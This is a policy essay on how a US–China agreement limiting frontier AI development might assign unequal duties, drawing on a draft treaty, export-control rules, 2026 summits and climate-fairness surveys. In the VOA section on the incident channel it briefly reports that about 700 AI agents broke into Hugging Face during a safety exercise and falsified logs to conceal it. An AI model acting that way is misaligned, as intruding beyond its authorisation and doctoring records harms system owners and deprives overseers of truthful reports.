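Finke assumes that American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) similarly estimate, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, though both figures are rough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

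The gap in chips seems to be much wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export controls at the time, so he had a reason to say so. But the supply chain favours the United States and its partners. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. China's supply chain is younger but already produces some notable AI chips.

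Chinese developers have stayed close to their American rivals partly by using foreign chips. The best one they can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few. They also rent computing power from data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Smugglers also bring in chips, and Scher and colleagues thought they had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100s by late 2025. That range is so wide that a negotiator who wanted to base limits on what each side already has would lack a reliable starting figure.

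The two countries also differ over open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because their developers publish the trained parameters. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observed that both governments had come to favour such models, but leading Chinese companies were publishing their best models while leading American companies published only less powerful ones. A year later, Chinese developers feared that Washington would restrict or ban their open models, according to a source at one of their laboratories whom Singh cites.

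### A freeze, a halving and a ceiling

Suppose the United States has AI chips with a total capacity of 100 and China has 20. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | United States | China | Total | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 100 | 20 | 120 | Permitted growth (none) |
| Both halve | 50 | 10 | 60 | Percentage cut |
| Common ceiling of 50 | 50 | 20, rising to at most 50 | 70, rising to at most 100 | Final limit |

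The American government could defend the freeze as equal, and the Chinese government could say the same of the ceiling. The freeze and the halving both preserve a lead of five to one. The ceiling could eliminate the lead, but it would slow AI development less than the halving would, because China could add up to 30 units and offset part of the 50 the United States gave up.

The ceiling's value to China depends on how quickly China can get chips. If its stock doubled every year, the stock would reach 50 in about sixteen months. If export controls held growth to 10% a year, reaching 50 would take almost ten years. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want to discuss the controls along with the ceiling.

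The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips by location or by user. If China rents a quarter of its capacity abroad, its 20 units consist of 15 at home and 5 in places such as Malaysia. Counting by location would put China at 15 and let its companies rent more abroad. Counting by user would put it at 20, but inspectors would need customer records from data centres in countries that might not have joined the treaty.

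A limit on the size of each training run would work differently from any of these rules. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows at most 10²⁴ operations in one run. At the speeds they assume, 100,000 H100 chips can perform that many in less than three hours, while a country with 20,000 such chips would need about fourteen. In two weeks, the larger stock could complete about 120 runs of that size and the smaller one about 24, all within the limit. More runs mean more experiments, so a cap on individual runs would leave the United States with part of its advantage.

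### Equal wording in two proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty as an example for governments to revise. It would ban every party from conducting training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto.

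These duties are formally the same for both countries but affect them differently. Those who wrote the draft list giving up the American technological lead among its drawbacks. The lead would not disappear at once, because both countries could keep using models they had already trained, but American companies could no longer extend it by training larger ones.

The draft's rules on chips would make it easier for China to buy AI chips but harder for it to stop depending on foreign ones. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, a far more generous rule than the American controls it would replace. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block those that China wanted. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. These rules already amount to a kind of exchange, although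 the draft never assigns the two countries different duties.

Inspection would be uneven too. A developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to both governments. If American developers have better methods, equal disclosure would reveal more to China than to the United States. The draft reduces this problem by allowing only techniques on an approved list in runs above that threshold, though a developer's data and engineering could still be valuable.

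Gathering chips into declared sites may put China in physical danger, because the chips would be easier to watch and, as the draft's commentary says, easier to disable. The treaty would permit sabotage or even military strikes, as a last resort, against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. China already hesitates to let inspectors count its warheads, so it may not want to give a stronger rival a list of its data centres.

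The equal vetoes would also let either country block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because the whole council would have to consent. Each country would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages. That might be enough to find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, whose size and electricity use are hard to hide, but a cluster of 100 chips would be much harder to find.

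Finke focuses mainly on how such a cap would end. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and it would require a state that left to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its large clusters.

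Finke's terms are also equal in form, though he notes that what governments want from such an agreement may depend heavily on the size of the gap when they sign. A fixed term probably suits the leader better than an unlimited one. When the cap expired, the country with more chips could increase its training faster, so the United States would only have suspended part of its advantage. China would worry that if it spent the cap's five years under export controls, it might end up further behind in chips than when it signed.

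### What each side could trade

Neither proposal gives the two countries different numbers. Negotiators who wanted to do that could combine several exchanges.

| Exchange | Who gives up what | How to check it | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or deeper training limits for the United States | The United States gives up part of its lead. China promises to accept a limit on a fixed date. | Inspectors at large data centres, power use, records of chip sales | Training can resume, but the lost months do not come back |
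| Limits on open-weight release | China gives up more, because its best models are open. The United States could promise not to ban the Chinese models that remain. | Anyone can see what a company publishes, but testing how capable a model is takes more work | Companies can start publishing again, but nobody can recall a published model |
| Inspection access | Both give up secrecy. The United States risks its methods and China risks revealing its sites. | Inspectors know at once if a host refuses them entry | Access can end, but inspectors keep what they have learned |
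| Relief from chip controls | The United States gives up some control over China's computing power. China accepts monitoring or training limits in return. | Sales records, chip registers and visits | Future sales can stop, but delivered chips keep working |

A head start for China would be the simplest of these to describe. If the United States stopped training larger models today and China agreed to stop seven months later, the two would end up about level, assuming China kept its present pace. If China stopped after four months, it would remain about three months behind. Negotiators could choose any date in between. But Chinese developers might advance more slowly without new American models to learn from, and the United States would have to stop first and trust China to follow. If China broke its promise in the seventh month, the United States could start again, but it would have lost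 most or all of its lead.

A deeper American limit requires a judgement about why American models are better. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Over seven months, that is a factor of

3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9.

If the American lead came entirely from better algorithms, China would need a cap about 1.9 times as high to train equally capable models. If the lead came entirely from larger training runs, equal caps would be enough. The two governments could therefore accept the same seven-month estimate of the lead and still defend different ratios between the caps.

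A head start for China and relief from chip controls would each reduce the American lead, so the United States would probably want a good deal of inspection and restraint on open models in return for granting both.

A limit on open-weight release could be worded the same for both countries, for instance as a ban on publishing any model above a certain level of ability. But it would affect China more as long as Chinese companies publish their best models and American companies do not. Timing matters more here than in the other exchanges, because the limit would not affect models published before it was agreed. The draft treaty treats the use of models already in circulation as impossible to stop, and is meant only to prevent large modifications to them.

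How easily the United States could reverse relief from chip controls would depend on what China received. Chipmaking machines would let China produce chips for many years, while chips usually remain useful for a few years. Rented computing power is the easiest to withdraw, because the hardware stays outside China and the supplier can cut off the customer. Renting would therefore be the obvious choice if the United States wanted to offer a concession it could later take back. For the same reason, China would value rented computing power less than chips of its own.

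### The September and November summits

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI, but they have not agreed on any limit on developing it. After Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, a White House fact sheet announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

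The American broadcaster VOA asked several analysts how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident had to be before they told each other.

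The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" by AI, then said it covered major military operations. The first version is much broader, since armies make many small decisions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version the leaders meant.

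That same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Measure | Where the terms appear | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | What it should produce |
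| Incident channel (September) | White House fact sheet | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Which decisions, and how to check |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Trump's remarks to reporters | Content, date and method |
| Chip restrictions (16 November) | American regulation | Which licences officials will grant |

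Only the chip restrictions contain a number, and the United States imposed them alone. The Commerce Department released them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reported that Trump was leaving for Asia. They were due to take effect on the day he met Xi.

Earlier controls mainly restricted shipments of chips. The new rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. It requires a licence above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100 chips at the rating Scher and colleagues give. By their timings, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the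 limit in the draft treaty, in about fifteen days. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to reach the treaty limit without triggering the new data-centre rule. The rule is meant to slow Chinese companies down, but monitoring a treaty limit would require a much lower threshold.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a summary from 30 November. This discretion could help in a negotiation, because the government could grant licences in return for Chinese commitments without changing the rule.

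### The case that unequal duties are negotiable

The main reason for optimism is that the two countries want different things. A seven-month delay, a shipment of chips and a promise not to publish a model will not be worth the same to Washington as to Beijing, so both could gain from an exchange even if they could never agree on a single number for both. Only these two countries are essential to an agreement, so neither could stay outside and benefit from the other's restraint.

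Both governments also recognise many of the same risks. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 Chinese and American documents, including laws, government policies and company papers. They coded the texts line by line in the original languages, and two of them then rated how far the countries' views overlapped. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the danger of telling users too little about how AI systems work.

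The study excludes international declarations, so the overlap it found is more than diplomatic politeness. But its documents were collected in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was an executive order by President Biden that Trump later rescinded. More importantly, two governments can agree that AI should be reliable and transparent without either being willing to train smaller models. So although the study is good evidence that the dialogue has something to discuss, it is weak evidence that the dialogue could produce limits.

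Trump's position has moved a little. In Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. A day later he announced guardrails with Xi and said the technology "may be too super". He may see a deal between two leaders as different from global regulation. If so, a bilateral exchange would suit him better than a treaty open to everyone.

Governments could also start with small steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible sequence that begins with a joint declaration, continues with secure communication channels, confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and only then adds binding limits. The September channel would be a small part of the second stage. Advance notice is a good place to try a mildly unequal duty. If both sides had to report every run above the same size, the United States would probably report more often, but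 it would not have to train any less.

### The case that they are not

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes unequal duties harder to agree on, because the United States does not want to give up its lead and China does not want a treaty that would preserve a lead it expects to overcome.

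The terms the two governments would accept depend largely on whether they think the race has an end. Werbach describes the Trump administration as believing that it can and should win the race, whereas China seems to see a long competition with no finishing line. If the winner will dominate the world, a seven-month lead could decide who wins, and the United States should not trade it away for anything. If competition will continue for decades, the lead is worth much less and could be traded. Scher and colleagues hold a third view, that whoever finishes first may destroy everyone, which would make the lead worthless. An American government that adopted their view could accept terms that one expecting to win would think foolish.

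Bessent's remarks in November were closer to the first position. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Many of the most worrying uses of AI also have military value. Werbach lists finding unknown software flaws, persuading people to become spies and disrupting an enemy's AI, and he doubts either country would give these up.

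China may not want the chips the United States is willing to sell. Trump said on 20 November that he would sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none, though he accepted that China would then make its own. If Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, offering more of them would do little to persuade China to accept restraint. Better chips would be a stronger incentive, but they would also do more to close the gap between the two countries.

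Congress could make it harder for a president to bargain away chip export controls by writing strict ones into law, since relaxing them might then require another vote. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees asked for the annual defence bill to include four measures on chip exports, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. One of these, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with rented computing power.

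Without a law, the controls are also easy to change, so China would have reason to doubt that relief granted by one administration would survive the next, or even the next disagreement within the same one. The November rule formally cancelled a rule that the Biden administration had issued less than two years earlier. It also reversed the Commerce Department's advice that its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such services.

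The slow pace of negotiation is another obstacle. The first strategic arms talks took from 1969 to 1972 to produce an agreement. If American and Chinese negotiators took as long, the lead they were negotiating over could double, disappear or pass to the other country before they finished. They could write a formula into the treaty instead of fixed numbers, but they would still have to agree on how to measure the lead.

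These objections apply most strongly to a treaty that would set the two countries' overall capacity. A smaller exchange might avoid several of them. The United States could license Chinese companies to rent computing power in a country such as Malaysia, on condition that the data centres report large training runs and that the companies do not publish the most capable models they train there. China would get computing power, and inspectors would not need to enter China. Either side could withdraw within weeks. Chinese companies would still have to trust a data centre that depends on American permission, and they could avoid the conditions by training at home. The November rule lets American officials issue such licences, but Bessent described its purpose as curtailing remote access and gave no sign of wanting to bargain over it.

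## Who would accept unequal AI duties as legitimate

A deal between the United States and China to exchange rented computing power for restraint could still fail if senators, citizens or other countries refused to accept it as legitimate. Climate negotiators could justify giving countries different duties by appealing to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Negotiators on frontier AI would need their own reason why one country should stop training larger models before the other, or why only one should restrict its open models.

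### Whether the climate argument carries over

In *On a Differential Law of War*, the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum (2011) considered extending CBDR to enemies, asking whether the United States should face stricter rules in war than weaker opponents such as the Taliban. She began with the arguments for CBDR in trade and environmental law. Its supporters appeal to distributive and corrective justice. They also argue that unequal duties may bring in more countries and so achieve more, and that a state uniquely placed to help another may have a duty to do so, which Blum calls Samaritanism.

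The argument about repairing harm transfers least well to AI. Rich countries became rich partly by polluting, but as Blum points out, countries do not necessarily owe their military power to the harm they have inflicted in war. Likewise, the United States did not gain its lead in AI by damaging China.

Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere, so old emissions still cause warming. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable behind. Even if a treaty counted past training, it would change little, because the amount has grown so fast. Suppose a country triples its training compute every year. For each unit it uses this year, it used a third of a unit last year, a ninth the year before, and so on:

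1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

This year's training therefore makes up two-thirds of all the training the country has ever done, so a rule based on all training to date would be close to one based on current training. By contrast, more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions up to 2019 came before 1990.

The nearest equivalent to accumulated emissions is the stock of published models, which nobody can recall. Counting these models would put more of the burden on China. China could reply that American export controls have held its companies back for years and that the United States should make up for this. Neither argument is likely to persuade the other government.

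The other grounds carry over better, but they do not all favour the same country.

| Ground | Who would owe more | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Past contribution | China, if published models count | Most past training does no lasting harm |
| Capability | The United States | Giving up capability may mean giving up security |
| Present risk | The United States for its most capable models, China for its open ones | Nobody has an agreed way to compare these risks |
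| Need for AI's benefits | Both, towards poorer countries | It does not settle how the two should divide duties between themselves |

The most obvious ground for a heavier American duty is capability, but a country that limits its AI gives up some of the capability that justified the heavier duty. Emissions cuts don't raise this problem, because a rich country that makes them stays rich. Blum found the same difficulty in war, where a strong army that spends money or risks soldiers to protect enemy civilians has less left to fight with. Dividing the burdens more fairly therefore also changes who is likely to win.

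Present risk seems the best basis for an American–Chinese agreement. Neither government would have to admit past wrongdoing, and the duties could change with the risks. Samaritanism supports narrower duties. A country whose model can find dangerous flaws in software everywhere may owe others a warning and a repair, but that alone would not require it to train smaller models.

### How a weaker rival might use the difference

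Blum's main worry was that the weaker side might exploit extra constraints on the stronger one. Suppose a powerful country is forbidden to bomb an enemy that has no air defences. The enemy might then have less reason to hide its fighters among civilians. But the powerful country would also have to send ground troops, who are easier to kill, and hiding among civilians might become more attractive. She concluded that nobody can predict the overall effect on civilians without knowing the kind of duty, the kind of war and what the weaker side wants.

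Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose China is seven months behind, as a rough estimate has it, and secretly keeps training for three months after the date it promised to stop. If American companies are still training at full speed, China remains about seven months behind. If they stopped seven months before that date to let China draw level, China ends up three months ahead. The American pause would have made cheating much more valuable. On the other hand, a country allowed to draw level has less need to cheat to catch up, so the effect could go either way.

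Some duties are also easier for the weaker side to exploit than others. Blum worried less about requiring rich countries to buy more precise weapons than about requiring them to risk more soldiers. Similarly, the United States could accept stricter safety testing than China without giving China much opportunity to exploit the difference, but halting training earlier than China would give it a large opportunity.

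Blum also considered a conditional arrangement in which both sides would always have to meet a basic standard, but the stronger side would do more only while the weaker side kept its own, lighter promises. Under an AI treaty of this kind, the United States could pause larger training runs for one month at a time and renew the pause only if inspectors confirmed that China was meeting its duties. This would limit the loss from Chinese cheating, but it would work only if China valued the next month of American restraint more than what it could gain by cheating now.

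### The principles each government invokes

At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed international regulation and "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian news outlet. He also called the United States the world leader in the technology and said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Asking the United States to do more because it is ahead would sound to him like a penalty for success. He could more easily defend a heavier duty if he accepted it in exchange for something he wanted from China, such as fewer dangerous open models.

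The Chinese government talks more about equality and development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also said, without naming the United States, that AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country".

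Zeng, Wang and colleagues develop similar ideas in a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. They want a global system centred on the United Nations, and they criticise countries that use export controls to gain an advantage. They say these controls have not stopped AI from spreading. The report's contributors include people from Tencent, Alibaba and the University of Cambridge, so it is not a statement of government policy, though it uses official phrases such as "a community with a shared future for humankind".

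China could use these principles to ask for chips and for a chance to catch up. But they would make it awkward for China to accept a permanently lower limit than the American one, or to close the open models it has offered to developing countries. The word "unequal" is also a problem, because Chinese people use "unequal treaties" to mean those that foreign powers imposed on China from 1842, beginning with the one that gave Hong Kong to Britain. A Chinese government could hardly present a treaty under that description, even if most of its unequal terms favoured China.

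The two governments would not have to agree on why their duties differed. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention while rejecting the idea that rich countries owed a debt for past emissions. An AI agreement could list each side's duties and leave out the justification, so Trump could call the agreement a good trade and Xi could call it a step towards equal development. This would make the agreement easier to sign, but the two sides would have no shared principle to apply when the technology changed and they had to revise the duties.

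### What the Senate would probably ask

The Byrd–Hagel vote of 1997 and the Jackson amendment of 1972 suggest that senators might demand two things of an AI treaty: binding duties for China and a final limit for the United States no lower than China's. A treaty that gave China a higher cap on training compute would fail the second demand. A treaty under which the United States stopped first and both countries ended with the same cap might meet both demands, provided China's later date was binding. A treaty that limited American training runs and Chinese open models might also meet them, but senators would then have to compare two different kinds of duty, and an opponent could always claim that the American one was heavier.

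They may also expect other countries to hold the United States to stricter standards whatever the treaty requires. Blum reports a widespread belief that this already happens in war. Journalists can travel with American forces more easily than with insurgents, for example, so they see more of what American forces do wrong. The Pentagon's 2005 defence strategy even listed "international fora, judicial processes, and terrorism" together as strategies of the weak. In AI, an equal duty to report accidents might similarly expose American companies to more criticism if reporters and courts could investigate them more freely than Chinese companies.

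A president could try to avoid the two-thirds vote. Ordinary majorities in both houses approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which was not a treaty in the constitutional sense. American law generally requires either a treaty or new legislation before a president can commit the country to militarily significant limits on its weapons. It is debatable whether that requirement covers a limit on training AI models, since the same model can write business software and help plan an attack.

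A president might also make a purely political commitment, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Donald Trump abandoned in 2018. China would therefore have reason to want a vote in Congress, even though Congress might reject the deal. If China had to give up something it could not recover, such as the secrecy of its data centres, it would probably value American ratification more than American negotiators would.

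### What Americans and Chinese consider fair

The best evidence on how the American and Chinese publics judge unequal duties comes from climate policy. In *A Fair Share*, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010) surveyed 909 people in the United States and 1,264 in four Chinese cities in late 2009. They asked respondents to suppose the world had agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60%, and then to choose between two options, four times. Each option combined a rule for dividing the costs among countries with an amount the respondent's household would pay until 2050.

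Carlsson and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much a household would pay each year to get a particular rule instead of the average of all four. A negative figure means people disliked the rule. The amounts are in dollars, adjusted for price differences between the countries.

| Rule for dividing the costs | Share paid by countries like the United States | Share paid by countries like China | Value to an American household | Value to a Chinese household |
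|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | $141 |
| Equal right to emit per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | $9 | $90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | $22 | −$154 |

Each public preferred the rule that cost its own country least. The Chinese ranking followed the costs exactly, and the American one nearly did. Chinese respondents cared far more about which rule was chosen. The difference between their favourite and least favourite rule was worth about $300 a year to them, compared with $44 for Americans. Chinese respondents would have paid only about $100 a year for the emission cut itself, so they seemed to care more about how countries shared the burden than about the cut.

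The size of the Chinese figure is doubtful. It comes to about 2% of household income, and Carlsson and colleagues suggest that some respondents may not have believed their government could collect the money. The Chinese sample was also urban and unusually well educated. But the ranking is plausible, and *A fair share* (2013), the peer-reviewed version, again found that respondents favoured the rule cheapest for their own country.

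Better information might not lead the two publics to agree. Americans with a university degree valued the rule that favoured their country about twice as much as other Americans did ($34 against $16), perhaps because they understood the figures better. Republicans also valued it more than twice as much as Democrats did. Still, dividing the costs by income was the second choice in both countries. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty based on capability, which both publics might tolerate as a compromise, though Americans may mind giving up a technological lead more than paying a slightly larger bill.

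In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) found the same national bias among American and Chinese college students. They also described the climate problem without revealing which countries were involved, so that students could not favour their own. Governments cannot do this with AI, because everyone knows which country is ahead. They could do something similar by agreeing on a formula for future duties while it is still unclear who will lead in ten years.

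The design of a treaty can also affect how many people support it. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a large survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The experiment varied an agreement's cost, how countries would share that cost, how many would take part and how the agreement would be enforced. Higher costs reduced support in all four countries, while features that made an agreement seem fairer and more effective increased it. In the United States, one set of changes raised support from 29% to 47%, just short of a majority.

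In a later experiment with about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States, learning that other countries were failing to cut their emissions did not weaken people's support for the way climate agreements were designed. But people may react differently when the country breaking its promise is a military rival that could gain an advantage from doing so.

A poll only about whether governments should limit AI cannot show whether people would accept unequal limits, because someone may want a treaty and still reject a heavier duty for their own country. A more useful poll would give Americans and Chinese the same choices, such as a freeze by both countries, a common ceiling, or an earlier American halt in return for limits on Chinese open models. Respondents would also learn how far each option would reduce their own country's lead or keep it behind.

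### Protection or exclusion for other countries

Most countries have no company close to the frontier of AI. They could benefit from an American–Chinese agreement without giving anything up, since it would restrain the developers most able to build dangerous systems and place no legal limits on these countries' own choices.

The two powers could enforce their limits by restricting the sale of chips or the use of foreign data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow military strikes as a last resort. A country that had no part in writing such rules could reasonably regard them as a claim to govern it.

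In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) argue that poorer countries have to live with AI rules made elsewhere and technology they had no role in designing, which they call a new form of digital colonialism. Yet they support unequal duties, proposing a binding treaty with tiered obligations and a formal role for poorer countries in making the rules. Ullah and Sohail are young lawyers from Pakistan, and their article is not evidence of what governments think, but it shows that someone can support unequal duties and still reject a bargain between two powers.

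Governments outside the bargain would also want different things. India prefers rules that can adapt to local needs over strict, uniform international ones, according to The Daily Jagran. It might accept a treaty that limited only the two leaders but resist one that set a ceiling for everyone. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more influence than most, because an agreement about advanced chips would depend on their companies.

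The interests of the United States and China conflict most with those of other countries over limits on open models. Xi has offered developing countries an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform through the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. If China agreed with the United States to stop publishing its best models, those countries would lose something they had been promised, while the two powers kept their own models. The developing countries would also be safer from criminals who misuse such models, but they might not think that a fair exchange unless they got access in some other way.

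Other countries would have most reason to fear a precedent like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons that the others must forgo. An American–Chinese limit could do the opposite if it restrained the two leaders and left everyone else free to advance to the same level. It would resemble the treaty if the two powers kept their most capable models and stopped others from building anything similar. The same cap on future training could have either effect, depending on whether other countries could obtain the older models or the chips to train their own.

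Other countries can raise these questions at the UN, where the General Assembly has decided to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The two powers could report their limits there and offer other countries safety findings, warnings about software flaws and access to computing power on stated terms. Discussion alone would not give those countries a say over the treaty, and voluntary offers may never materialise. A binding promise of access would be better evidence that the two powers wanted to reduce danger and not just to keep competitors out.

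### When an equal rule keeps one side ahead

The simplest objection to unequal duties is that they are unfair, because a rule should treat everyone alike and a country that has invested more in AI should not have to wait for its rival. This objection has some force, since the American lead took work and money, and a treaty that removed it without giving anything in return would be hard to defend to the people who paid for it.

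But an equal rule can also favour one side. Blum notes that the laws of war allow bombing military targets from the air and forbid hiding fighters among civilians. Both rules apply to everyone, but they favour the side with the air force. She writes that someone who knew only the rules might imagine that wars were fought between equals, like boxers of the same weight.

A freeze on AI chips would do something similar. In the earlier example, where the United States has 100 units of computing capacity and China has 20, a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Without a treaty, the United States has to keep working to stay ahead, and China may overtake it. The freeze would give the United States protection it does not now have, so China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a later date, a temporary limit or better access to chips.

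One way to test either proposal is to imagine the positions reversed. An American government with 20 units would be unlikely to accept a permanent freeze from a Chinese government with 100, and it would probably ask for the same concessions China would ask for now. This suggests that equal wording is not enough to make the freeze fair, though it does not prove that every concession is fair.

The two governments could write unequal duties as a general rule. Whichever country had the most capable models would stop first, and the other would stop when it reached the same level or after an agreed number of months, whichever came sooner. Today that would require more of the United States. If China took the lead before the rule took effect, it would have to stop first. American senators might find this easier to accept than a treaty that named the United States as the country to stop first. They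 could also ask Chinese negotiators whether China would still sign if it expected to be ahead.
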